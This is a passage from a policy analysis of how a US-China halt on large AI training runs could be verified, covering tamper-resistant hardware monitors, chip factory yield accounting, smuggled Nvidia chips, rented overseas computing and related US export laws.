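Washington would have the same two problems with Chinese hardware. If Huawei's Ascend chips signed reports that they were doing only permitted work, American officials would doubt the reports because Chinese companies have a legal duty to cooperate with the authorities. If a Chinese company supplied monitors for American data centers, they would expect it to steal model weights. The United States stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment in 2022, largely because of what the Chinese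 government might make the companies do. The CAC's case against the H20 rested on a similar suspicion. American companies can face such pressure too. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

### Equipment for two suspicious owners

Nuclear inspectors have names for the two kinds of trust that monitoring equipment needs. The inspecting country must *authenticate* it, which means satisfying itself that the readings are true. The host must *certify* it, which means satisfying itself that the equipment is safe and gives away no secrets. Nvidia could do neither for Beijing, and Huawei could do neither for Washington. Several other approaches might each provide part of what is needed:

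| Approach | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors outside the AI chips | What crosses the monitored cables, whoever made the chips | What unmonitored chips are doing |
| Open designs | That reviewers from both sides found no hidden function in the plans | Whether the finished device matches the plans |
| Older manufacturing processes | Whether a dismantled device matches the plans | Whether old chips are fast enough for the job |
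| A separate device built by each side | That a country's own device produced the reading it received | What the visiting device might leak, or what the host might do to it |
| Random selection | That widespread tampering is unlikely | A flaw in every unit that examiners fail to recognize, or tampering after selection |

With a monitor outside the chip, neither country has to trust the other's AI chips. A network tap works the same way on an Nvidia cluster as on a Huawei one. It can also be built so that it can't shut anything down. A glass splitter in a fiber-optic cable can divert a little of the light into the monitor, and if the monitor has no transmitter facing the cable, it can't send the chips a command.

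The monitor still has to send its findings out of the building, and the host will worry about what else it sends. It helps if each side builds its own device. If an American monitor and a Chinese one receive the same light in a Chinese data center, the Chinese operators can recompute the American device's hashes, as in Cankaya's design, and block any output that doesn't match, without having to understand how the device works.

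The American device would also have to sign its hashes, or Washington couldn't be sure that the host hadn't forged them. Some signature methods use a random number, and a rigged device could choose that number to leak the host's data a few bits at a time. Engineers would therefore need a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. They would also have to shield the device to stop it leaking data by radio, and the host would want to destroy the device's memory at the end rather than let the Americans take it home.

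The United States would be leaving its device in the custody of China, which could try to heat it, open it or feed it false signals. Seals and cameras would help, but they raise the same question of who builds them, and China might defeat them while no inspector was present.

Open designs would let engineers from both countries, as well as outside researchers, look for hidden functions. Openness usually helps because many reviewers find more flaws than a few. That argument is a little weaker here, because an intelligence agency that finds a useful flaw has good reason to keep it secret, and its government might approve the design because it knows how to break it.

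Even if both sides trust a device's design, a factory could add circuits that aren't in the plans. Such additions are easier to find in older chips. An ordinary light microscope can distinguish details down to about 200 nanometers, and the features on chips from the 1970s were thousands of nanometers wide. Modern AI chips have billions of features far too small for such a microscope. Alexander Glaser, who helped devise the film test for warheads, has since worked with Moritz Kütt on a prototype warhead-checking device built around the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers had no reason to build in a way to deceive future arms inspectors.

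Such a processor would be far too slow to tap an AI cluster. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 billion bytes a second, while a 6502 typically ran at about a million cycles a second, so 50,000 bytes would arrive in every cycle. It might protect a key, check a seal or display the final yes or no. Hashing the traffic would require newer chips, which examiners would have to study with electron microscopes, one thin layer at a time. Both countries can make chips a few generations behind the best, so neither would depend on the other's factories.

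Dismantling a chip destroys it, so inspectors can check only a sample, which should be chosen at random. Suppose one country builds 100 identical monitors. The other picks 20 at random to dismantle and 20 to install, and keeps the rest as spares. If the builder has rigged ten monitors, the chance that at least one of them is dismantled is about 90 percent. If it has rigged only one, that monitor has a 20 percent chance of being dismantled and the same chance of being installed.

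These odds assume that the examiners would recognize a rigged unit, which is a good assumption for a 6502 but a doubtful one for a modern processor. They also apply only to the selection itself. Afterward, both countries would have to approve any software change and guard the chosen units and the spares. Otherwise the host could wait for a monitor to fail, or make it fail, and install a replacement that nobody had picked at random.

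## Could inspectors account for the AI chips China makes itself?

Inspectors could not count Chinese-made chips using tracking devices on American chips, or using customs records and Nvidia's sales figures, which cover only what foreign companies ship to China. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Nvidia's market share fell to 34 percent, so about 1.3 million chips came from other companies, including Huawei, most of them presumably Chinese.

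China's output is still small next to America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship. But a covert program could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year using about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 percent of Huawei's output for 2026. To rule out such a cluster, inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of the chips, and no published estimate comes close to that accuracy.

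### From wafer to processor

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A factory prints dozens of identical rectangles, called dies, on the wafer, then tests them and cuts them apart. Many don't work, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging plant mounts the good dies beside memory (two dies in each of Huawei's current Ascend processors), and the finished processors go into servers.

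Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the dies. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses to print its finest features. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more dies. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that around 20 percent of the dies made with SMIC's newest processes are usable.

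Other companies want the same production lines, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes fifteen of them. One, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

Huawei is also building factories for itself. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing network of shell companies involved in this work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that two new plants will serve Huawei but that their ownership is unclear.

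The most powerful AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes most of China's supply. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks abroad, mostly from Samsung, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects them to use up these stacks in 2026.

Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the processor. At Huawei's 2026 production rate, parts for about 600,000 unfinished processors would exist at any moment, and inspectors would have to track those too.

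### Why the estimates disagree

Analysts disagree even about past production. One widely reported figure for Huawei's 2025 output is 200,000 Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at 805,000.

Their forecast for 2026 now looks far too low. In September 2025 they expected China to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million Ascends of all types.

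Memory explains much of that difference. Patel and colleagues thought the slower memory found in phones and laptops was unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then designed the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses this slower memory, and planned to make 750,000 in 2026. An analyst who tracked only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have missed half of Huawei's production.

Some estimates differ because they count different things. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die processors (IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). TrendForce, as quoted by Global Times, forecasts 5 million "high-end AI chips" for China in 2026. That total may well include foreign chips, since IDC's figures imply that all companies, including Nvidia, shipped about 2 million in the first six months.

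Analysts also disagree on how many wafers SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues gave a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its advanced output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting output of about 20,000.

Inspectors inside the factories could settle most of these disputes about new chips, but they would still need to know how many chips China had made before they arrived. The two estimates for 2025 alone differ by 600,000 processors. Inspectors could compare old wafer logs with invoices and electricity bills, much as nuclear inspectors examined the operating records of South Africa's enrichment plants after it gave up its bombs. But a government that planned to cheat would have time to falsify those records before signing an agreement.

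### What the MIRI draft would monitor

In Article VI of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose that monitors follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Monitors would also track the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitors couldn't track its output.

The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. If negotiators extended its rules for data centers and broken chips to the factories, the procedure might look like this:

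1. Each country declares its chip factories, and inspectors count the blank wafers that go in.
2. Cameras watch the exits and the places where wafers leave the production line.
3. After testing, inspectors count the good dies and the rejects.
4. At the packaging plant, they count the dies and memory that arrive, the processors that work and the ones that fail.
5. Each working processor gets a serial number, and inspectors follow it to a declared site.
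6. Rejects stay under seal until inspectors see them destroyed.

The totals have to balance at every step. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals on this scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. It also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect, which might help with the factories Huawei is still building.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so inspectors could start by locating those machines. That works for the factories that supply Nvidia, but SMIC makes AI chips with DUV machines instead, which are much more common and also print ordinary chips.

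SMIC makes phone processors on its advanced lines as well as AI chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. Inspectors who saw only the AI production could miss a small diversion elsewhere in the building, but watching every line would also expose the work of customers who have nothing to do with the halt.

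A ban on all new AI chips would be simpler to check. Scher and colleagues consider a ban but prefer to let production continue, because the chips would be useful for permitted work. They would let the Executive Council cap annual output so that neither country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. Beijing would probably dislike a ban even more than a cap, because a ban would freeze China's stock of chips while Nvidia had such a large lead.

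### How a false yield could hide chips

Suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies and 40 percent of the dies worked, but it told inspectors that only 30 percent did. The wafer numbers and yields are illustrative. The number of dies per wafer is calculated from Epoch AI's approximate die sizes.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Candidate dies on each wafer | 80 | 143 |
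| Good dies reported each month (30%) | 240,000 | 429,000 |
| Good dies actually made (40%) | 320,000 | 572,000 |
| Hidden dies | 80,000 | 143,000 |
| Two-die processors they could supply | 40,000 | 71,500 |

Some processors would fail in packaging. If a fifth did, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 32,000 of the processors in the first column would work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. One month of this deception would therefore supply about 19,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months at the speeds used earlier for hidden clusters.

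Real yields may be lower. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the dies for one of Huawei's small phone processors work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so at the same defect rate the yield would be about 18 percent for the 910C and 35 percent for the 950. But the number of hidden dies depends on the gap between the true and reported yields. With 800,000 candidate dies a month, underreporting the yield by ten percentage points would hide 80,000 working dies, whether the true yield is 40 percent or 20 percent.

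Inspectors couldn't dismiss a reported yield of 30 percent as implausible, because yields vary between factories and usually rise with experience. But they could test some of the rejects. The factory would have declared 560,000 dies defective, of which 80,000, or one in seven, worked. If the working dies were still in the pile, testing 20 rejects at random would find at least one about 95 percent of the time.

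The factory might swap good dies for junk, so inspectors would need to guard the dies from the moment of testing. They would also have to watch the tests, because a rigged testing machine could fail a good die. Even dies with real faults can be usable. Chipmakers often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest, and a covert program would presumably accept such partly disabled chips.

Destroying every reject while inspectors watched would solve most of this problem, because a factory that understated its yield would have to destroy the good chips it had reported as rejects.

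The dies would be easy to smuggle out, since 80,000 910C dies would weigh about 100 kilograms and fit in the trunk of a car. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could stop vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left the factory gate. Chip inspectors couldn't rely on gate checks and would need cameras inside the factory.

Nuclear inspectors face a comparable problem with plutonium. They add what a plant received to what it had at the start, then subtract what it shipped and what remains. The difference is never exactly zero, even when nothing is missing, because nobody can measure liquids and powders exactly. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

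Dies are easier in this respect because they are solid objects that inspectors can count exactly. But the count has to include defective ones, just as nuclear inspectors measure the plutonium in a plant's scrap. Neither method can detect an undeclared factory, even if the accounts at the declared ones balance perfectly. An advanced chip factory needs huge clean rooms and hundreds of specialized machines, so intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding one than of finding the chips it had made.

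### What Washington could do with the numbers

Beijing seems never to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into its chip factories, but it would probably object that yields and production capacity are industrial secrets with military value. As with data centers, it would also expect Washington to use the findings to target its export controls.

American analysts already use outside estimates of China's chip production to argue for restrictions. Patel and colleagues identified HBM as China's bottleneck, then urged Washington to restrict CXMT. The Council on Foreign Relations uses estimates of Chinese output to argue for keeping export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the US government needs better information about Chinese computing to enforce its existing policies. Inspectors would replace these estimates with exact numbers.

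China has disclosed some information about its chipmaking. In November, CXMT's chief executive told investors that yields had improved at the company's factories, though the report in the state-run Global Times gives no figures. Beijing also revealed a vulnerability when its negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks, as Patel and colleagues point out. Yet *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, also in Global Times, argues that American restrictions have less and less effect. If Beijing really believed that, it would have less reason to hide its yields.

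The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, shows what Chinese officials might fear. It would restrict sales of DUV machines and advanced etching tools to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill would shift controls from individual factories towards whole companies and their affiliates. The bill's supporters want to stop five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, from buying equipment for an older factory and moving it to an advanced one. American allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before Washington imposed its own on the allies' companies.

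Like the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act is part of the defense bill that Congress still has to pass. Eastland reports that lawmakers have softened one provision, so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

Inspections under a halt would produce the information that officials would want when applying this law. An inspector who followed wafers through a Chinese factory would notice machines arriving from an older plant and learn which machines broke down most often. An American official could then refuse permission to repair the machines SMIC needed most.

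Export controls also make it harder to recognize when a company is complying with a halt. A Chinese company might hide a factory behind a shell company just so it can keep buying foreign equipment, but during a halt, American officials would have to consider whether the factory was secretly supplying AI chips. The company couldn't clear itself without revealing the purchases.

The United States would also have concerns, because the draft's factory rules apply to both sides. Most of Nvidia's processors come from TSMC in Taiwan, and a Chinese inspector there would see the techniques that SMIC would most like to learn. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, but they don't discuss how Taiwan would view inspectors from Beijing.

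### Could inspectors count less?

China might find inspections easier to accept if they stayed out of SMIC's factories and counted only memory. AI processors can't work without it, and few Chinese companies make HBM. But Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much this would miss:

| Processor | Number | Memory | Would a count at China's HBM factories include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
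| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | No |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | No |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Yes |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | No |

Only 16 percent of the processors would show up. That share should rise as the foreign stockpile runs out and CXMT expands, but Huawei could make more chips like the 950PR. Their slower memory makes them better suited to running models than to training them, but they have the same processing dies as the 950DT, and a government with no better option might train on them anyway.

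Memory is more useful as a cross-check. The 40,000 hidden 910Cs in the example would need 320,000 HBM stacks every month, or about 3.8 million a year. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026, so China couldn't have finished those processors with its own HBM. This check will get weaker as CXMT makes more HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote more than three times as many wafers to HBM by the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026.

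Inspectors could also count the finished processors at the packaging plants. This would require China to disclose little extra, because the draft's register already lists every processor in a large cluster. It would also keep SMIC's yields secret. But it would miss any dies sent to an undeclared packaging plant, and a secret packaging line would probably be much easier to set up than a secret chip factory. Packaging is one of the Chinese chip industry's strengths, and Epoch AI notes that American export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment for stacking dies.

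A more ambitious solution would be to use the information barrier from warhead inspections. A machine could receive the counts of wafers, good dies, rejects and finished processors, and display only whether they balanced. Inspectors would know from the register how many processors China had made, but without the number of wafers or rejects they couldn't calculate the yield. The machine's sensors would need the same protection against tampering and spying as the monitors in a data center. Inspectors also couldn't be allowed to see the production line, or they could count the wafers themselves.

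Washington could promise not to use inspection data for sanctions, but Beijing couldn't check whether it kept the promise. An American official who had read an inspection report would still know what was in it when discussing the next set of controls. Congress might also ignore a president's promise.

A freeze on new chip controls for as long as the halt lasted would be easier to verify, because laws and export rules are public and Beijing would learn of a violation at once. Washington would lose a way to slow China's chip industry, though a cap on production could make up for some of that. If Congress had already passed the MATCH Act, a freeze would leave it in place, including the power to refuse repairs, unless the negotiators also dealt with existing controls.

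The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires the Executive Council to approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment by consensus, after considering whether the receiving country might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The United States could therefore veto SMIC's purchases, and would have the inspectors' figures when deciding whether to do so. China could likewise veto new machines for chip factories in the United States.

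## How would smuggled chips and rented foreign computing be counted?

Even perfect records from China's chip factories would miss much of the computing that Chinese companies use. Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips into China in breach of American export controls, and Chinese companies rent more chips in other countries. American companies also build data centers abroad, and Beijing would want those counted.

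### How many chips reached China

The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the smuggled total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about a third of China's AI computing. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. For the export end, it counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false, and raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its central estimate is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, but this is largely a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of dealers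 (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). The median estimate is 530,000 from the export end and 700,000 from the Chinese end.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). A ChinaTalk analyst built on that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method for the Chinese end of its own estimate, so all three may share mistakes.

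Customs records provide a separate check on these estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap supports the estimates without proving them.

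None of these estimates is precise enough to check a Chinese declaration. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's range differ by about 160 times the 8,000 H100-equivalents that a covert program would need to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

### What the cases establish

Two cases account for nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and neither had been tested in court when the estimate appeared in April 2026.

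| Case | Size in H100-equivalents | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Four defendants, November 2025 | 126 | Federal charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal |
| Supermicro employees, March 2026 | About 141,000 | Federal charges |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | Press reports of a gap in its inventory |

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports a case that Epoch AI lists as 400 A100s. The A100 is an older chip, so the case made little difference to China's total.

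The March 2026 charges concern far more computing. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also claims that the front company couldn't have used most of the servers it bought and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

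Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion* traces it to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, set up in 2023. By November 2025, Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's survey of its sites found about 86,000. The other 50,000 allegedly went to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules, and Nvidia said it had found no diversion and no Chinese shareholders, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

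Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't prove where the 50,000 processors are.

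In addition to large diversions, restricted chips have reached China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks.

### Honest only by confessing

To prove that it was keeping a halt, China would have to give Washington evidence that its companies had obtained chips in breach of American law. Under the MIRI draft, China's register would include the chips' serial numbers where available. Nvidia could use these to look up who first bought each chip, and American investigators could then investigate where it went next.

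Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so a Chinese owner would have little to fear at home. But the United States could add the owner to its Entity List, and the owner's suppliers abroad could go to prison. Some owners would probably hide their chips from Beijing as well. If American intelligence then found 5,000 undeclared H100s at a Chinese university, it would struggle to tell whether the university was avoiding sanctions or the government was preparing a banned run.

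A company might not know that it had a violation to report. A 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Many companies assumed it didn't. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took the position that such rentals had already been illegal, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department says that violators of the older rule should report themselves.

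The obvious remedy is an amnesty, in which Washington could promise not to prosecute anyone or blacklist any company over chips that China declared by a deadline. A president can pardon federal crimes, but a later president could still blacklist the companies, and Congress could pass new sanctions. Smugglers who expected an amnesty would also hurry to bring in more chips. To discourage this, Washington could limit the promise to chips made before negotiations began. Nvidia's records should show when the chips were made.

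An amnesty for buyers alone would be easier to defend in Congress. But sellers would still face prison, so they would have a strong reason to persuade their customers to keep quiet.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would reward people who report export violations, which could help find undeclared chips. During an amnesty, however, the rewards would also encourage insiders to report the companies that Washington wanted to come forward. Negotiators might therefore limit rewards to reports of chips still missing after the amnesty deadline.

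Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could buy chips from their owners, or let the owners keep title and offer them cheap electricity if they move the chips into monitored buildings. They rate such programs as very useful to a government collecting clusters of about 100 chips or fewer in its own country, but only somewhat useful for convincing another country that it has collected them all.

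### Declaring chips without their history

China could also declare its chips without saying where they came from. Inspectors would count them and attach their own numbered seals, without recording Nvidia's serial numbers. This would be enough to monitor the declared chips, but it would make undeclared ones harder to find. If US officials knew that 50,000 particular chips had gone missing, they couldn't tell how many of them were on the Chinese register.

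Listing hashes instead of serial numbers wouldn't hide the numbers, because Nvidia could hash every number it has ever issued and look for matches. An information barrier, like those experts have designed for warheads, might work better. Washington would load its list of missing chips, Beijing would load the serial numbers of its declared chips, and the machine would show only how many matched. If 45,000 of the 50,000 chips on Washington's list matched, Washington would know that 5,000 were still missing, but not which companies had the other 45,000.

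The two governments would have to fix the American list of chip numbers in advance, because otherwise Washington could identify chips by submitting one number at a time. Beijing could cheat by entering the numbers of chips it was hiding. To prevent that, a sealed reader would have to take the numbers directly from the chips at declared sites.

Counting by capacity would reveal even less. China would declare that a site had 50,000 H100-equivalents without listing the chip models. Inspectors could time a test job, but the operator could slow the chips down during the test. Inspectors could count the chips instead, but they would need to know the models to calculate the capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, is worth about two and a half H100s. If China passed off 10,000 B200s as H100s, the site would have about 15,000 more H100-equivalents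 than China had declared. This would be less dangerous than a hidden site, because the extra capacity would still be monitored.

Inspectors with good access to the chips could therefore verify a halt without knowing the chips' history. The less they can see at the sites, the more they need the sales records, which would expose the smuggling.

### Chips in somebody else's country

A company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centers over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of that capacity, he said, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

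*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 can be rented commercially. Chinese customers use only some of these, but even 0.1 percent of them would be 9,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

American companies have foreign computing too. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center project in Abu Dhabi in 2025. If it had as much computing per megawatt as Google's Omaha site, it would hold about 840,000 H100-equivalents. A halt that covered only American and Chinese territory would leave it out.

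Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 American-designed chips in Malaysia from an owner in Singapore. All four countries' governments could claim a say over the chips. Under American export controls, whether a chip needs a license already depends on its location, owner and user, and a halt agreement could use any of these to determine who declares it.

| Basis | Recent American rule | Who would declare the 5,000 chips under a halt | What it could miss |
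|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Malaysia | Chips in countries outside the agreement |
| Ownership | Licenses for sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they operate | Singapore | Rented chips, and owners that hide their backers |
| User | Licenses for foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers above a set size | China | Customers that use a front company or split their orders |

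Ownership is the easiest of these to disguise. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Two months later, according to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese company Inspur held only 33 percent of Aivres, an American server maker that reportedly supplied Megaspeed. Washington then suspended the 50 percent rule until November 2026 in exchange for a pause in China's new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A halt would need a definition that neither government could suspend in exchange for concessions.

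Because ownership is also a poor guide to who uses a chip, the Commerce Department focused on users in the remote-access rule it released on November 16, 2026. A data center anywhere in the world needs a license if it uses chips subject to American rules and gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after its chips arrive, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

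That threshold is strict for an export control but loose by the standard of the MIRI draft. 750 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Limits based on percentages would be looser still. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 100,000 H100-equivalents could comply and still rent 49,000 to one Chinese developer, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

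### Training across several sites

A developer could also rent a little computing in many places. The American rule adds together sites that share workloads, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The MIRI draft likewise treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together. Both rules depend on somebody noticing the connection. A company that rented 700 H100-equivalents from each of twelve unrelated providers would have 8,400 altogether, but each provider would see only one fairly small customer. (Slow connections between the sites would waste some of that computing.)

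Inspectors could catch this by comparing customer lists across countries or by monitoring traffic between sites. The American rule might help with the lists. Under it, exporters should keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers' ownership, and a refusal to provide the information counts as a warning sign. But the lists would also reveal who buys computing from whom, including many customers with no connection to either country.

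Location is probably the best basis for a register. A chip may have several owners and thousands of users, but it can only be in one place, and inspectors need permission from the government there to visit it. Owners and large users could report separately to their own governments, so a cluster missing from Malaysia's list might still appear on China's or Singapore's.

The training ban itself should apply to developers wherever the chips they use are located. Otherwise, a company in Beijing could get around it by renting computing in Malaysia. The MIRI draft seems to work roughly this way, since each member must declare clusters within its jurisdiction and also stop any "entity within its jurisdiction" from carrying out a banned run. The draft doesn't specify what happens when the developer is in one country and the chips are in another.

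Malaysia has taken a first step toward a register. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries already covered by the new license rule don't need a license, but their suppliers must send Washington monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and end users of each shipment. Beijing would presumably want these reports under a halt, since they describe much of the American computing that its own inspectors can't reach.

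Washington's current approach would make other governments wary of joining. It claims authority over American chips wherever they are, and the Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia might accept international inspectors more readily if they weren't also gathering evidence for American penalties.

Chinese developers would also be wary of declaring foreign chips. In July 2026 the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot, which had just released its Kimi K3 model, were using advanced American chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. If Moonshot declared any foreign chips under a halt, it might reveal to investigators whether it was using American ones.

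### The AI Overwatch Act

WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has authority for all of its remote-access rule. The department used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill to change the law. That bill hasn't passed.

The AI Overwatch Act could settle the matter. It began as a bill to give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. In November the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese remote access to them. A scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed increased support for the bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill and the Chip Security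 Act are both part of the defense bill, which Congress still has to pass.

A ban on remote access might simplify a halt by moving more Chinese computing back to China, where Beijing would have to declare it. It might also push Chinese customers towards front companies, which would make the foreign chips harder to count.

The AI Overwatch Act would conflict more directly with the MIRI draft's treatment of trade. Under the draft, AI chip sales between members have a presumption of approval as long as the technical body tracks the chips, so access to chips is a reward for joining. If the act became law, Washington couldn't offer China access to the most advanced chips unless Congress changed the law again.

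### Countries outside the agreement, and Taiwan

Other countries also matter as competitors. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years. They think the two governments together could persuade nearly all other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to computing, and by sanctioning those that refuse.

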